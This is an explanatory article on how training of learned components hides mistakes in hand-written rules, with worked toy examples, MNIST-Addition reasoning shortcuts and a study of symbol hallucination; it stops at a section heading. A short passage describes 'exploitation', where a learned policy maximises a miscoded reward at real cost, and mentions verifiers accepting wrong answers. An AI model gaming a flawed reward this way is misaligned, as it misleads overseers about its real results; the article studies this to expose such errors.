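# Do learned components hide errors in hard-coded rules?

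## How training can hide a mistake in a fixed rule

Many AI systems combine a hand-written component with one fitted to data. A forecasting centre may add a neural network to the equations of atmospheric physics. A robot may learn to walk by trial and error while a hand-written filter blocks movements that would tip it over. A developer may train a language model on mathematics problems and use a short program to mark the answers. People can inspect the hand-written component, which needs no data, and the learned component can pick up regularities that nobody knew how to write down.

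The hand-written component can also be wrong. Training adjusts the learned component until the whole system scores well, so a good score may not reveal the mistake. How often and how completely training hides the mistake depends on details of the system, which this section explains with an example small enough to work by hand.

A *fixed rule* here is any part of a system that people write and training does not change, such as a program, an equation, a constraint, a filter, a checker or a written principle. The *learned part*, usually a neural network, is the part with parameters, or adjustable numbers, that training changes. A *specification error* is a difference between the fixed rule as written and the rule its writers intended. It can be a typo or a missing condition that nobody thought of.

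An error in a fixed rule can be obvious when a system runs the rule as written, but it can be harder to notice when a learned component adapts to the rule. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) reports an audit of advertising safety rules that a system had compiled into executable form. Vague terms such as "large" or "many" made up 86% of the compilation errors, and missing conditions made up 55% of the rest. One rule that lacked a single condition had an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 1.3, and adding the condition raised the score to 100.

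### How the two parts fit together

In the simplest arrangement, a known model makes a prediction and a network adds a correction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes hybrid models in which the known part supplies the main structure and the learned component represents processes that are unknown or would take too much computation. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) applies the idea to industrial dryers and calls the correction a "residual compensation term". River-flow models can take a similar form.

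In other systems, the parts run in series. A network converts a picture into a symbol, such as a digit or a leaf shape, and a program computes the answer from that symbol. The symbol is called a *concept*.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a fixed rule often checks the learned part's actions before they take effect or scores its output. A *policy* is the learned rule that an agent, or a language model trained this way, uses to choose what to do. A *safety filter*, also called a shield or safety layer, is a fixed component that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks an answer and issues the training reward. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*).

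All these arrangements are usually trained end to end, with every adjustment based on a single number computed from the whole system's output. That number does not indicate which component caused a bad result.

### The smallest example

Suppose the true relation between an input x and an output y is y = 2x. A programmer means to code this and types 3x. At x = 5 the rule gives 15 where the right answer is 10, and in general it overshoots by x. Now add a learned correction g(x), so that the system outputs 3x + g(x), and train g on correct pairs of x and y. The squared error on one pair is

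(3x + g(x) − 2x)² = (x + g(x))²

and this is zero exactly when g(x) = −x. The trained system outputs 3x − x = 2x. The error has vanished from the output, and the rule still reads 3x.

Suppose the learned part is g(x) = wx, where w is a single adjustable number that starts at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves w slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The squared error is (1 + w)²x², and its slope with respect to w is 2(1 + w)x². If the squared inputs average 1 and the step size is 0.1, each step moves w a fifth of the remaining way to −1. The system outputs about 2.11x after ten steps and about 2.01x after twenty.

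Training never changes the 3, because it treats it as a constant. *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026) explains that in hybrid medical models, the gradient flows back through the network but does not reach the mechanistic model, which affects training only by determining the residual that the network has to learn. The network fits that residual in the same way whether it comes from biology that nobody understands yet or from a programmer's mistake.

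Letting training adjust the coefficient as well does not help by itself. If the rule is ax, then a = 3 with g(x) = −x fits perfectly, and so does a = −40 with g(x) = 42x. Takeishi (2026) describes the general case in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*. If the network is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach is about equally small for every setting of the scientific model, so the quality of the fit no longer identifies the right setting.

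Takeishi discusses penalising the size of the correction as one remedy. This works well in the toy case when a is adjustable, because a = 2 is the only value that gives a perfect fit with no correction. If the rule is fixed at 3x, a penalty of weight λ on g(x)² gives g(x) = −x/(1 + λ) and leaves an error of λx/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, half of the mistake stays visible, which makes the system less accurate. Takeishi also points out that a suitable penalty is much harder to design when the two parts combine in a more complicated way than a sum.

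Training can hide mistakes even in ordinary systems. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, which warns that training "fails silently", gives an example. Programmers often enlarge a set of training images by adding mirror images. If the code mirrors a picture but doesn't swap its "left" label for "right", the network can still work pretty well, because it can learn to detect mirrored pictures and swap its own predictions. In another case from the essay, a coding bug mixes data from unrelated examples, and the network learns to ignore the unrelated data. The essay adds that a misconfigured network will mostly "silently work a bit worse", so training often hides the mistake only partly.

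The toy example can also show training hiding only part of a mistake. Suppose g(x) can take only values between −1 and 1. For inputs from 0 to 1, it can still equal −x, and the output is exactly right. For larger inputs, the best available correction is −1, which leaves an error of x − 1, or 4 at x = 5. Tests that use only inputs from 0 to 1 will not reveal this error.

A narrow range of training data can have a similar effect even when the network has no such limit, because training then doesn't determine the network's output outside that range. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, lists generalisation beyond the training domain among the main difficulties of learned correctors.

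When a learned component feeds its output into a fixed rule, training moves the error caused by a mistake in the rule from the final answer to the value passed between them. For example, a network might read a gauge from a photograph and pass its reading c to a rule that outputs 3c when it should output 2c. Training on correct final answers pushes c towards two thirds of the true value. If the gauge shows 6, the network passes on 4 and the rule returns 12, which is the correct answer. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of concepts that still yields correct final answers under the given rules.

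### Compensation, compliance and exploitation

In every version so far, the learned part changes its behaviour so that the whole system gives the right output despite a wrong rule. This *compensation* depends on the correct pairs of x and y, and small changes to the set-up produce quite different results.

Suppose the programmer has no measurements and generates the training answers by running the rule. The target is now 3x, so the best correction is zero and the training error is zero from the start. The system gets a perfect score even though it is off by x on every input. This is *compliance*, in which the learned part follows the wrong rule as written and the scores hide the error.

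Suppose the learned part now chooses x, the number of units a workshop makes, up to ten. Each unit costs 2.5 and is worth 2, so the workshop should make none. The coded reward credits 3 per unit, so a real loss of 0.5 per unit appears as a gain of 0.5. Training pushes production to ten units, with a reported gain of 5 and a real loss of 5. This is *exploitation*, in which the learned part finds and repeats behaviour that the wrong rule rewards and its designers did not want. It differs from compliance, where the system makes the error on whatever inputs arrive, because training steers the system towards inputs where the error increases the reward.

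*Masking*, the broader term, means that the tests in use no longer show the specification error, whatever the reason. All three behaviours can cause it.

Which of these happens depends first on whether training receives an *independent signal*, meaning information about the intended outcome, such as labels or measurements, that does not pass through the fixed rule. The pairs of x and 2x were such a signal. Without one, a more flexible network does not help, because nothing in training distinguishes 2x from 3x. The result is then compliance or exploitation, depending largely on how much freedom the learned part has to choose its situations. The same concern applies to reward checkers, whose verdict may be the only feedback that training receives.

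An independent signal helps little if the learned part cannot offset the error. If the programmer in the gauge example had typed 0 instead of 2, the rule would return 0 for every reading, and no value of c could correct the answer. Training would stall at a high error, which is inconvenient but useful, because the programmer can see that something is wrong.

Tests usually check final answers on familiar inputs, which are the least informative measurement here. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026) discuss a pendulum whose real motion includes friction and an outside push. The hand-written part of their model contains only the ideal pendulum equation, and a network has to account for the rest. They explain that even a perfect match to the distribution of the observed data does not guarantee that the model has recovered its parts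 correctly, because an expressive network can overpower the physics. Measurements taken inside the system are much more informative. Takeishi remarks that learning such hybrids would become trivial if data on the scientific model's own output were available. In the toy case, running the rule alone at x = 5 and seeing 15 is enough to reveal the mistake.

### A measure of the hidden share

To compare cases it helps to have a number for how much of an error training hides. The following measure comes from no published source; it is a simple yardstick made for the comparison:

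hidden share = 1 − (gap after training ÷ gap without the learned part)

Each gap is the difference in performance between a system with the right rule and one with the wrong rule. If the wrong rule lowers accuracy by 40 points on its own and by 10 points once each system has a trained network, the hidden share is 1 − 10/40, or 75%.

When the correction with a limit of 1 is trained on the whole range under test and scored by average absolute error, the hidden share depends on the test inputs. It is 100% for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, 75% for 0 to 2, 36% for 0 to 5, and 19% for 0 to 10, although the mistake in the code is the same each time. Scoring by squared error instead raises the 36% to 49%. A hidden share therefore depends on the rule, the learned part and the test together, and it means little when quoted without the test.

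The measure rests on several assumptions.

- Someone has to know the right rule. In practice this mostly restricts the measure to a *seeded error*, a known mistake put into a fixed rule on purpose to see whether the tests in use notice it.
- Both systems need the same data, network and training budget, and the gap without the learned part has to be clearly larger than the noise between runs.
- The system has to be able to run without its learned part. A sum can. A program that waits for a network to read digits cannot, and the nearest substitute is to feed it the true digits.
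- The score has to reflect the intended outcome. In the compliance example the hidden share against the true answers is zero, since training corrected nothing. Against answers generated by each rule, both gaps are zero and the ratio has no value.

The hidden share can also be high because the network is strong enough to do the whole task alone. The right rule and the wrong one are then equally redundant, so the gap between them closes. A negative share means that training widened the gap, which can happen through exploitation.

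### Camouflage and robustness

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in process plants where people supervise automatic controllers. A sudden breakdown is fairly easy to notice, but automatic control can "camouflage" a system failure by counteracting changes in the variables, so that a trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. She wanted the automatic equipment to monitor the variables for unusual movement as well, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously." She was writing about plant failures, and her controllers did not learn, so applying her point to a wrong line of code and a trained network is an analogy. It is a close one, because in both cases one component works to keep the output on target, and people watch the output.

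Engineers often want this behaviour. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) give everyday examples, such as network protocols that resend lost data and routing algorithms that find a way around failed links. They also call this masking, and use the word approvingly, as designers of fault-tolerant computers usually do. An example with a learned component comes from weather forecasting. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) adds a neural network to the physical model of the Integrated Forecasting System and describes the network as a model of the physical model's error. The developers train the network because they know the physics is imperfect, so the error isn't hidden from them.

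This kind of compensation is called *robustness* when people want it. The arithmetic is the same as in unnoticed compensation; the difference is whether people expected a fault and can see how much the system is correcting. A user who needs only the right output seems to have no reason to care whether the rule is wrong, as long as the inputs stay in the tested range and nobody uses the rule for anything else. The error matters when a colleague copies the 3x into another program that has no correction, or when a scientist reads the coefficient as a fact about the world.

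Two flights show what can happen when a crew doesn't know that the autopilot is compensating for a fault. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, recounts how a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, the autopilot balanced an aircraft that was losing fuel from one wing, without alerting the crew. The captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right only after a crew member happened to notice an odd fuel reading.

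Norman proposed only that the autopilot signal when it was compensating more than usual. The position of the wheel already showed this, but nothing drew attention to it. Similarly, plotting g(x) in the sum 3x + g(x) reveals the compensation, because the plot is a straight line falling away from zero, when there should have been nothing to correct. The gauge reader's output has no comparable sign, since a 4 looks like any other reading unless someone checks it against the photograph.

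## Reading handwritten digits with a wrong addition rule

Researchers who combine neural networks with logic programs often test them on MNIST-Addition, a task named after the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images, for example a 4 and a 1. A network reads a digit from each image, a fixed program adds the two digits, and training compares the result with the correct sum, 5. Each pair is labeled only with its sum, so the network has to learn to recognize digits without seeing their individual labels.

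DeepProbLog is a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. In this task, the network outputs a probability for each of the ten digits for each image. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that have the labelled sum. For a label of 5, these are the six pairs from (0, 5) to (5, 0). Training adjusts the network to raise that total. If no pair makes the program return the label, the label's probability is exactly zero.

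### Concept maps and how to count them

A network can get every sum right and still misread the digits. Suppose the training data pairs 0 only with 3, and 1 only with 2, so that every label is 3. A network that swaps 1 and 2 still gets every sum right. If each of the four kinds of image must be assigned a different digit from 0 to 3, eight assignments fit all the labels, and only one of them is correct (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*).

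Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a theorem that counts such solutions. Write g for the true digits in an example and r(g) for the right answer. A concept map m takes the true digits to the digits that the network reports, so m(g) = g if the network reads everything correctly. The map fits the training labels when

r(m(g)) = r(g) for every g in the training data.

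Any map that meets this condition without being correct is a reasoning shortcut. The theorem assumes that each image determines its digits and that the digits determine the label. It then follows that the number of best-scoring solutions in which the network assigns each image a single reading equals the number of maps that meet the condition. These solutions all have the same training score, so longer training does not favor the correct one.

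The number of possible maps depends heavily on the network's input. If one network takes both images at once, it can output any pair of digits with the right sum. When n pairs share a label, there are nⁿ ways to map them, and the total is the product over all labels. For the full addition task, this gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps. If the same network processes each image separately, only one map m is possible, because the pair (a, a) has the label 2a, which forces m(a) = a.

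*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature and reports a more general result for shared networks. If a group of identical items has a different label for each possible item, as doubles do in addition, then reducing the label error towards zero also reduces the concept error towards zero.

Models do learn shortcuts when they exist. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog and two other methods, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, on every combination of two digits until they had 30 near-optimal models of each kind. When the network processed both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks learned a shortcut. None of the models learned one when the network processed the images separately. The learned shortcuts tended to be crude, with the network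 outputting a single pair of digits for many pairs with the same sum.

### The same task with a wrong program

These results assume that the program is right. The survey by Marconato and colleagues makes the assumption explicit by requiring the program to give the true label for every set of concepts. But its definition of a shortcut uses separate symbols for the program and the true rule, so the assumption is easy to drop. Let w be the program as written and r the right rule. Training can compensate fully for the error if there is a map with

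w(m(g)) = r(g) for every g in the training data.

A network that takes both images as input has such a map whenever the wrong program can produce every label in the data, because it needs only one suitable digit pair for each example. The requirement is stricter for a network that reads each image separately, because its reading of an image has to work with every image it is paired with.

The results below are derived from this condition, not from experiments. They assume that all 100 ordered pairs of digits are equally likely and, at first, that the network gives each digit only one reading.

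Suppose the program returns the sum of its two inputs plus 2. If the digits are read correctly, it gets every pair wrong. Now suppose one network reads both digits, and let m(a) be its reading of digit a. For a pair of equal digits to come out right, 2m(a) + 2 must equal 2a, so m(a) = a − 1. Reading each digit as one less also works for mixed pairs. For example, 7 and 5 become 6 and 4, and the program returns 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. But 0 has no digit below it, so every pair that contains a 0 fails. The other 9 × 9 = 81 pairs are right.

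No other shared map does better. A digit's *shift* is the reported digit minus the true digit. A pair is correct when its two shifts add to −2. If k digits have a shift of −1, they form k² correct pairs with each other, and the remaining 10 − k digits form at most (10 − k)²/2. Since 0 can't have a negative shift, k is at most 9, and the total can't exceed 81.

If zeros never occur, the shared network gets 100%, and the doubles rule out any other map that would. This is awkward for the theory, because under this wrong rule the doubles guarantee that a network with perfect sums has misread every digit, whereas under the right rule they guarantee that it has learned the correct ones.

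Now suppose the program adds only 1 too much. It can't get a double right, because 2m(a) + 1 is odd and 2a is even. For any other pair, the two shifts must add to −1, so exactly one of them must be negative. If a fraction p of the digits have negative shifts, the program can get at most a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the pairs right, which is never more than half. A shared network can reach this limit of 50 pairs by reading 0 to 4 correctly and 5 to 9 as one less.

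Using separate networks for the left and right images avoids the problem with doubles. The left network reads each digit correctly, and the right network reads each digit as one less. This gives the correct sum for the 90 pairs whose right-hand digit is not 0. If the task is addition modulo 10, where only the last digit of the sum counts, the right network can also read 0 as 9, which makes the answer correct for all 100 pairs.

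The table gives the largest number of pairs that each arrangement can get right. Correct readings would get none right in any row.

| Error in the program | One shared network | Two separate networks | One network that sees both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 too much | 81 | 81 | 97 |
| Adds 1 too much | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Adds 2 too much, modulo 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adds 1 too much, modulo 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

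The network that takes both images as input fails only when the program cannot produce the label. For example, a program that adds 1 too much can never produce a sum of 0. If training finds the best map, these figures also equal the hidden share in percent, because the right program would score 100% and the wrong one scores 0% on the true digits.

Counting the solutions does not always reveal the error. With two separate networks and addition modulo 10, exactly ten pairs of maps fit perfectly whether the program is correct or adds 1 too much.

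The limits for a shared network change if it splits its probability between different readings of a digit, because DeepProbLog outputs the sum with the highest total probability. Suppose the program adds 1 too much, and the network reads 0 correctly but gives every other digit a 55% chance of being one less and a 45% chance of being itself. For two nonzero digits, the right sum then has a probability of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%, while the sum one lower has 30.25% and the sum one higher has 20.25%. For a zero and a nonzero digit, the right sum has 55%. The most probable sum is therefore right for 99 of the 100 digit pairs, all except two zeros.

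Likelihood training also favours hedging, because a firm reading that misses the label gives the label zero probability, and the penalty for that is infinite. If the double zero is left out, 55% is the best value for a mixture of this form. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss the error, but it still shows in the model's confidence in its answers, which stays near one half however long the model trains.

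Logic Tensor Networks pick the most probable digits before applying the rule, so hedging does not help them. With the same mixture, they would get only 18 pairs right.

### The even-odd benchmark

Real training sets rarely contain every combination. Marconato and colleagues built a benchmark called MNIST-EvenOdd with only 16 of the 100 pairs, half of them made of even digits and half of odd ones. For a shared network, the even pairs give four equations:

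- m(0) + m(6) = 6
- m(2) + m(8) = 10
- m(4) + m(6) = 10
- m(4) + m(8) = 12

The odd pairs give four more sums with the same totals: 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. The design follows *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023), which showed that four sums with these totals allow a shortcut and that DeepProbLog learns it in practice.

Each group has five unknowns and four equations, which leaves one free choice. If m(6) = t, then m(0) = 6 − t, m(2) = 8 − t, m(4) = 10 − t and m(8) = t + 2. All five values are digits only when t is from 1 to 6. The odd digits also have six solutions, so 6 × 6 = 36 maps fit.

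Marconato and colleagues mistakenly give the number as 7 × 7 = 49. They rule out m(8) = 3, which works, and allow m(8) = 2 and m(8) = 9, which don't. Takemura and colleagues searched by computer and found 36 maps, the correct one and 35 shortcuts. Only one shortcut uses each digit once. It reads 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2, 4.

Trained models do learn these shortcuts, even with a shared network. Marconato and colleagues reported F1 scores for sums of 85.1 with DeepProbLog, 99.3 with Semantic Loss and 98.1 with Logic Tensor Networks. The F1 score for digits was 0.3 or less for all three.

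The missing pairs also allow a wrong program to fit all the labels. If the program adds k too much, where k is at least 1, the only change to the equations is that each total falls by k. Then t can take any value from 0 to 6 − k, and (7 − k)² maps fit all the labels. That gives 36 maps when the program adds 1 too much, the same number as for the right program, and 25 when it adds 2 too much.

The benchmark can completely hide an off-by-one error that would limit a shared network with firm readings to 50% on the full data. No pair in the benchmark contains the same digit twice, so the problem with doubles never arises. The network can cancel the error by reading 0, 2 and 4 correctly and 6 and 8 as one less, because each even pair contains either 6 or 8 but not both.

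At k = 6 only one map remains. For instance, it reads 0 and 6 as 0, and the program turns 0 + 0 into 6. Someone who judged programs by how few maps fit would consider this one the safest of the seven (k = 0 to k = 6), although its error is the largest.

### Checking whether the map is unique

Takemura and colleagues treat the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver searches for every assignment of digits that satisfies the rules and labels. They first looked for a simple test of whether the correct map is the only valid one-to-one map. They proved that if it is, swapping any two digits in it must break some constraint, but they showed with a small example that this condition is not sufficient. In the example, there are three images, and each reading must be one more than the last, modulo 3. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, yet no swap of two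 digits turns one into another.

They also proved that deciding uniqueness is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every problem. The solver took about 0.3 seconds on the even-odd benchmark. On two driving benchmarks with 21 concepts each, it reached the limit of 10,000 maps in about half a second.

When the program is wrong, the most useful part of the algorithm is a check it runs before the search. The analysis assumes that correct readings satisfy the constraints, and the check tests this assumption. If it fails, the algorithm stops and reports that the intended map is invalid. With a program that adds 2 too much, it would stop at the first equation, since 0 + 6 + 2 is not 6. The check needs no trained network, but it needs labels that did not come from the faulty program.

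### Whether the usual remedies would expose the error

Researchers designed the remedies for shortcuts assuming that the rule is correct. If the rule were wrong, the remedies' effects would differ a lot from one another.

*Reconstruction* requires the network to keep enough information to redraw its input, which discourages it from reading two different digits as the same one. When the data contain no zeros, reconstruction would not expose the program that adds 2 too much, because the network can read every digit as one less without losing information. Even under the right rule, reconstruction alone did not help on the even-odd benchmark in experiments by Marconato and colleagues, where digit F1 stayed at 0.1 or below.

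Concept labels, which give the true digit in some images, are much more promising. Under the right rule, labels for 4 and 9 are in principle enough to determine all ten digits of the even-odd benchmark. But the labels alone produced digit F1 scores of only 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks and 21.5 for Semantic Loss. Adding a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits evenly raised these scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5.

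Suppose the program adds 1 too much and the network has the same labels for 4 and 9. Exactly one map now fits everything, including the concept labels. It reads 0, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 correctly and 1, 3, 6 and 8 as one less. The error stays hidden, even from a spot check on the labelled digits. A single labelled 6 would produce a conflict. Adding reconstruction would too, because this map reads both 0 and 1 as 0. If the program adds 2 too much, the labels for 4 and 9 already produce a conflict, because reading 9 correctly would force the network to read 1 as −1.

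Labels for all ten digits would always expose a program that adds too much, because the network could then fit the digits or the sums but not both. But conflicts like this can have other causes. Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes in which fixed rules connect 21 concepts, such as obstacles and traffic lights, to the car's permitted actions. Concept labels raised the concept F1 score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. For left turns, many of the concept labels were poor. The drop in the action score could come from a bad rule, bad labels or a harder training problem, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

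Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use rules that give the network almost as much information as concept labels would. Their task, MNIST-Half, has only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Instead of a general addition rule, they write a separate rule for each sum that specifies its digits. If the label is 6, for example, the network must report 2 and 4. They found that these rules greatly reduced shortcuts.

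It also removes the adder and therefore the error studied here, but a mistake in the list would be at least as hard to notice. If a programmer wrote "2 and 5" for the label 6, the network could satisfy the rules by reading every 4 as a 5. No other sum in the task contains a 4, so nothing in the training data would contradict that reading. The network would then be following a wrong rule, whereas with the adder it compensated for one.

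Training on a second task is the other strong remedy. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). Across all three methods, digit F1 was about zero when the networks were trained only on sums, 37.6 to 78.1 when they were trained only on products, and at least 98.3 when they were trained on both.

If the adder in this task adds 1 too much, one map fits all three sums. It reads both 0 and 1 as 0, 2 as 1, and 3 correctly. The first two products are still correctly 0, but the third should be 3, and the misread digits give 0 × 3 = 0. No map fits both tasks, so the combined training error cannot reach zero. That gives someone a reason to look for a fault, although the error doesn't show which of the two programs contains it.

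This works because the multiplication program does not use the faulty adder. If the second task had been to decide whether the sum is greater than 10, using the same adder, the misread digits would have given the right answer to both tasks.

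## Leaf and family-relation programs that cannot give the right answer

The limits for the faulty adder come from calculation. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in trained systems.

They compared two ways of supplying a program with symbols. In the first, a network learns to produce the symbols by training through the program, as in the digit task. Their main example is Scallop, a language that combines neural networks with logic programs. In the second, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) is given a short prompt with a few examples, then extracts the symbols from the input and passes them to the program. Because the foundation model isn't trained on the task, the symbols it produces can't adapt to the program's mistakes.

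Three of their benchmarks matter here. The CLUTRR task is to read a paragraph about a family and work out how two of its members are related. The Leaf task is to identify a plant's species from a photograph of a leaf, and the CLEVR task is to answer questions about a picture of geometric objects.

In one CLUTRR question, the foundation model (Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model) extracted the correct facts, but the program couldn't deduce an answer from them. Scallop's network compensated by producing the false fact that "Benjamin is the son of Timothy", and the program then returned the right answer.

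Stein and colleagues then took the questions that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong, and measured how often Scallop's symbols were true.

| Task | Scallop accuracy | Gemini accuracy | Share of true symbols where only Scallop was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 40.0% | 76.0% | 0.00 |
| Leaf | 81.1% | 40.5% | 0.16 (human judgement) |
| CLEVR | 75.0% | 76.5% | 0.14 |

The share for CLUTRR was zero, and it could have been higher only on questions where Gemini misread the text. When Gemini reads the facts correctly and the program still fails, any system that gets the right answer from the same program must have given it different facts, so the share for those questions has to be zero.

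The group is also fairly small. Gemini got 76% of the family questions right, so at most 24% can be in it. The best foundation model reached 79% with the program, which suggests the program works for most questions. Scallop's network got only 40% right overall, so inventing facts corrected some answers but did not make the system good at the task.

The leaf result covers a much larger share of its benchmark. Scallop beat Gemini by about 41 percentage points, so at least about 41% of the test leaves must be in the group.

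This position paper argues that prompting foundation models can replace much of the training in such systems. Its figures on how often the symbols were true cover only questions that the trained system, Scallop, got right and the prompted system got wrong. It gives no matching figure for questions that both got right, where Scallop's symbols may have been true more often. The individual examples are also hand-picked, so they show that a trained network can output false symbols that lead to the right answer, but not how often this happens across all its correct answers.

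### What people saw in the leaves

The leaf program is a decision tree from a plant database that identifies a species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one leaf, Gemini reported a smooth edge and a glossy surface. Scallop's network reported a finely serrated edge and a smooth surface, and from these the decision tree identified the right species.

The dataset doesn't record the leaves' true properties, so Stein and colleagues paid ten people to judge them. Each person answered 45 yes-or-no questions, 15 for each property, about whether Scallop's reading was correct. The questions covered only leaves that Scallop alone had classified correctly and on which the two systems disagreed about the property.

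The raters judged Scallop wrong in 58.8% of cases for margin, 60.0% for shape and 46.7% for texture. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.32, 0.34 and 0.05. We can therefore learn almost nothing about Scallop from the texture figure. People apparently couldn't tell a leaf's texture from these photographs.

The other two majorities are also modest. Participants needed a high-school education and English as a first language, but no knowledge of plants. They took just over six minutes on average, or about eight seconds per question. The ratings are reasonable evidence that Scallop's readings often differ from what a casual viewer sees, but weaker evidence that a botanist would reject those readings.

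### Two causes under one name

Stein and colleagues use the term *symbol hallucination* when a network predicts symbols that don't appear to be in the input but lead the program to the correct output. They deliberately include both imperfect programs, where only wrong symbols produce the right answer, and correct programs where several readings of the input do, which is the reasoning shortcut in the digit task.

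Running the program on the true symbols distinguishes the two cases. If the answer is wrong, the program is at fault, and training on final answers pushes the network away from the true symbols. If the answer is right, an accurate network would have scored just as well, but training did not favor it.

By this test, the Benjamin example comes from an imperfect program, but the CLEVR example does not. In the CLEVR example, Scallop's network labelled a large blue sphere as small, but the answer happened not to depend on that sphere. Gemini labelled the sphere correctly but got a cube wrong that did affect the answer. Scallop's mistake looks like an ordinary misreading of the image.

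The leaves are harder to classify. Another photograph shows a folded leaf that looks oblong. Gemini called it oblong, while Scallop's network called it elliptical, which is correct for the species. The decision tree may describe the species accurately but be a poor rule for photographs, because it needs properties that a particular picture doesn't show. The network could recognize the species from the whole picture and then output whatever margin, shape and texture the tree requires for that species. Stein and colleagues think it partly memorized peculiarities of the dataset. Adding 3% noise to the images lowered its accuracy by 11 points, compared with 6 for the prompted system.

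Playing cards give a clearer example of a correct program that allows several readings of its inputs. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a task in which a card's value is its rank times a number for its suit. The 3 of clubs is worth 3 × 2 = 6 and the 2 of spades is worth 2 × 3 = 6, so a network can confuse them without changing the final answer. In five training runs, accuracy on the final answer converged to the same level, but accuracy on the cards settled at very different levels. The problem disappeared in a version of the task where every card had a unique value.

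In their survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest using such differences as a diagnostic, by training several models and checking whether they agree on the concepts. This works best when there are many shortcuts, but it can fail completely when the program is wrong. With the adder that adds 2 too much and no zeros in the data, only one shared map gives perfect sums, so every model with perfect sums would misread the digits in the same way.

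### Replacing the program

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) distinguishes two things that a score can measure. A system is *output correct* on an input if its final answer is right, and *symbol correct* if the network passes the true symbols to the program. When the program is correct, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the shortcuts in the digit task showed.

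The guarantee fails when the program is wrong, because a symbol-correct network then gives a wrong answer wherever the program errs. It therefore scores worse than a network that compensates for the errors. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025), which studies how to train networks with a knowledge base, notes that when the knowledge base is poor, worse task performance can be a sign of a better training algorithm. It recommends measuring how well the network agrees with the knowledge base instead of relying on task accuracy.

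Symbol correctness is useful because a network that reads symbols correctly should still work when someone replaces the program. Bembenek and Murray give the example of replacing a + b with a − b, which turns a system that adds handwritten digits into one that subtracts them, with no further training. In a more alarming example from the survey by Marconato and colleagues, a driving network confuses pedestrians with red lights, which does no harm while the rules say to stop for both. But under the rules for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the vehicle drives on when there are pedestrians in the road.

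The choice of replacement matters a lot. For example, when an adder adds 2 too much, one network compensates by reading every digit from 1 to 9 as one less, so it reads 7 and 5 as 6 and 4.

- With a correct subtraction program it returns 6 − 4 = 2, which is right. The two misreadings cancel for every pair, so this test would miss the problem entirely.
- With a correct multiplication program it returns 24 instead of 35, and it gets every other product wrong too.
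- With a corrected addition program it returns 10 instead of 12. Accuracy on sums falls from 100% to zero.

In the last case, a programmer who finds and fixes the bug will see the score collapse, and may well conclude that the fix was wrong. The family program's score could also collapse after a repair, because the network would still supply false facts that the program no longer needs.

When a network fails with a replacement program, the failure doesn't show whether the original program was wrong. Bembenek and Murray trained networks to add digits with a correct program, using three training methods and 100 random starting points for each. Output accuracy ended at least 30 points above symbol accuracy in 7 of the 100 runs with one method and 6 of the 100 with another. In such runs, the network had typically learned to read a digit d as either d + k or d − k, which gave the right sum about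 half the time. These networks would also fail with a new program.

Misread symbols can also undermine formal proofs. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that a guarantee covers what users want only if the specification captures their intention and the symbols keep their meaning. With the faulty adder, someone could prove that the output is always at least 2 more than either input. The proof is valid for the digits the network reads, but when the compensating system reads a handwritten 7 and 1 as 6 and 0, it returns 8, which is only 1 more than the handwritten 7.

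### Letting the rules change
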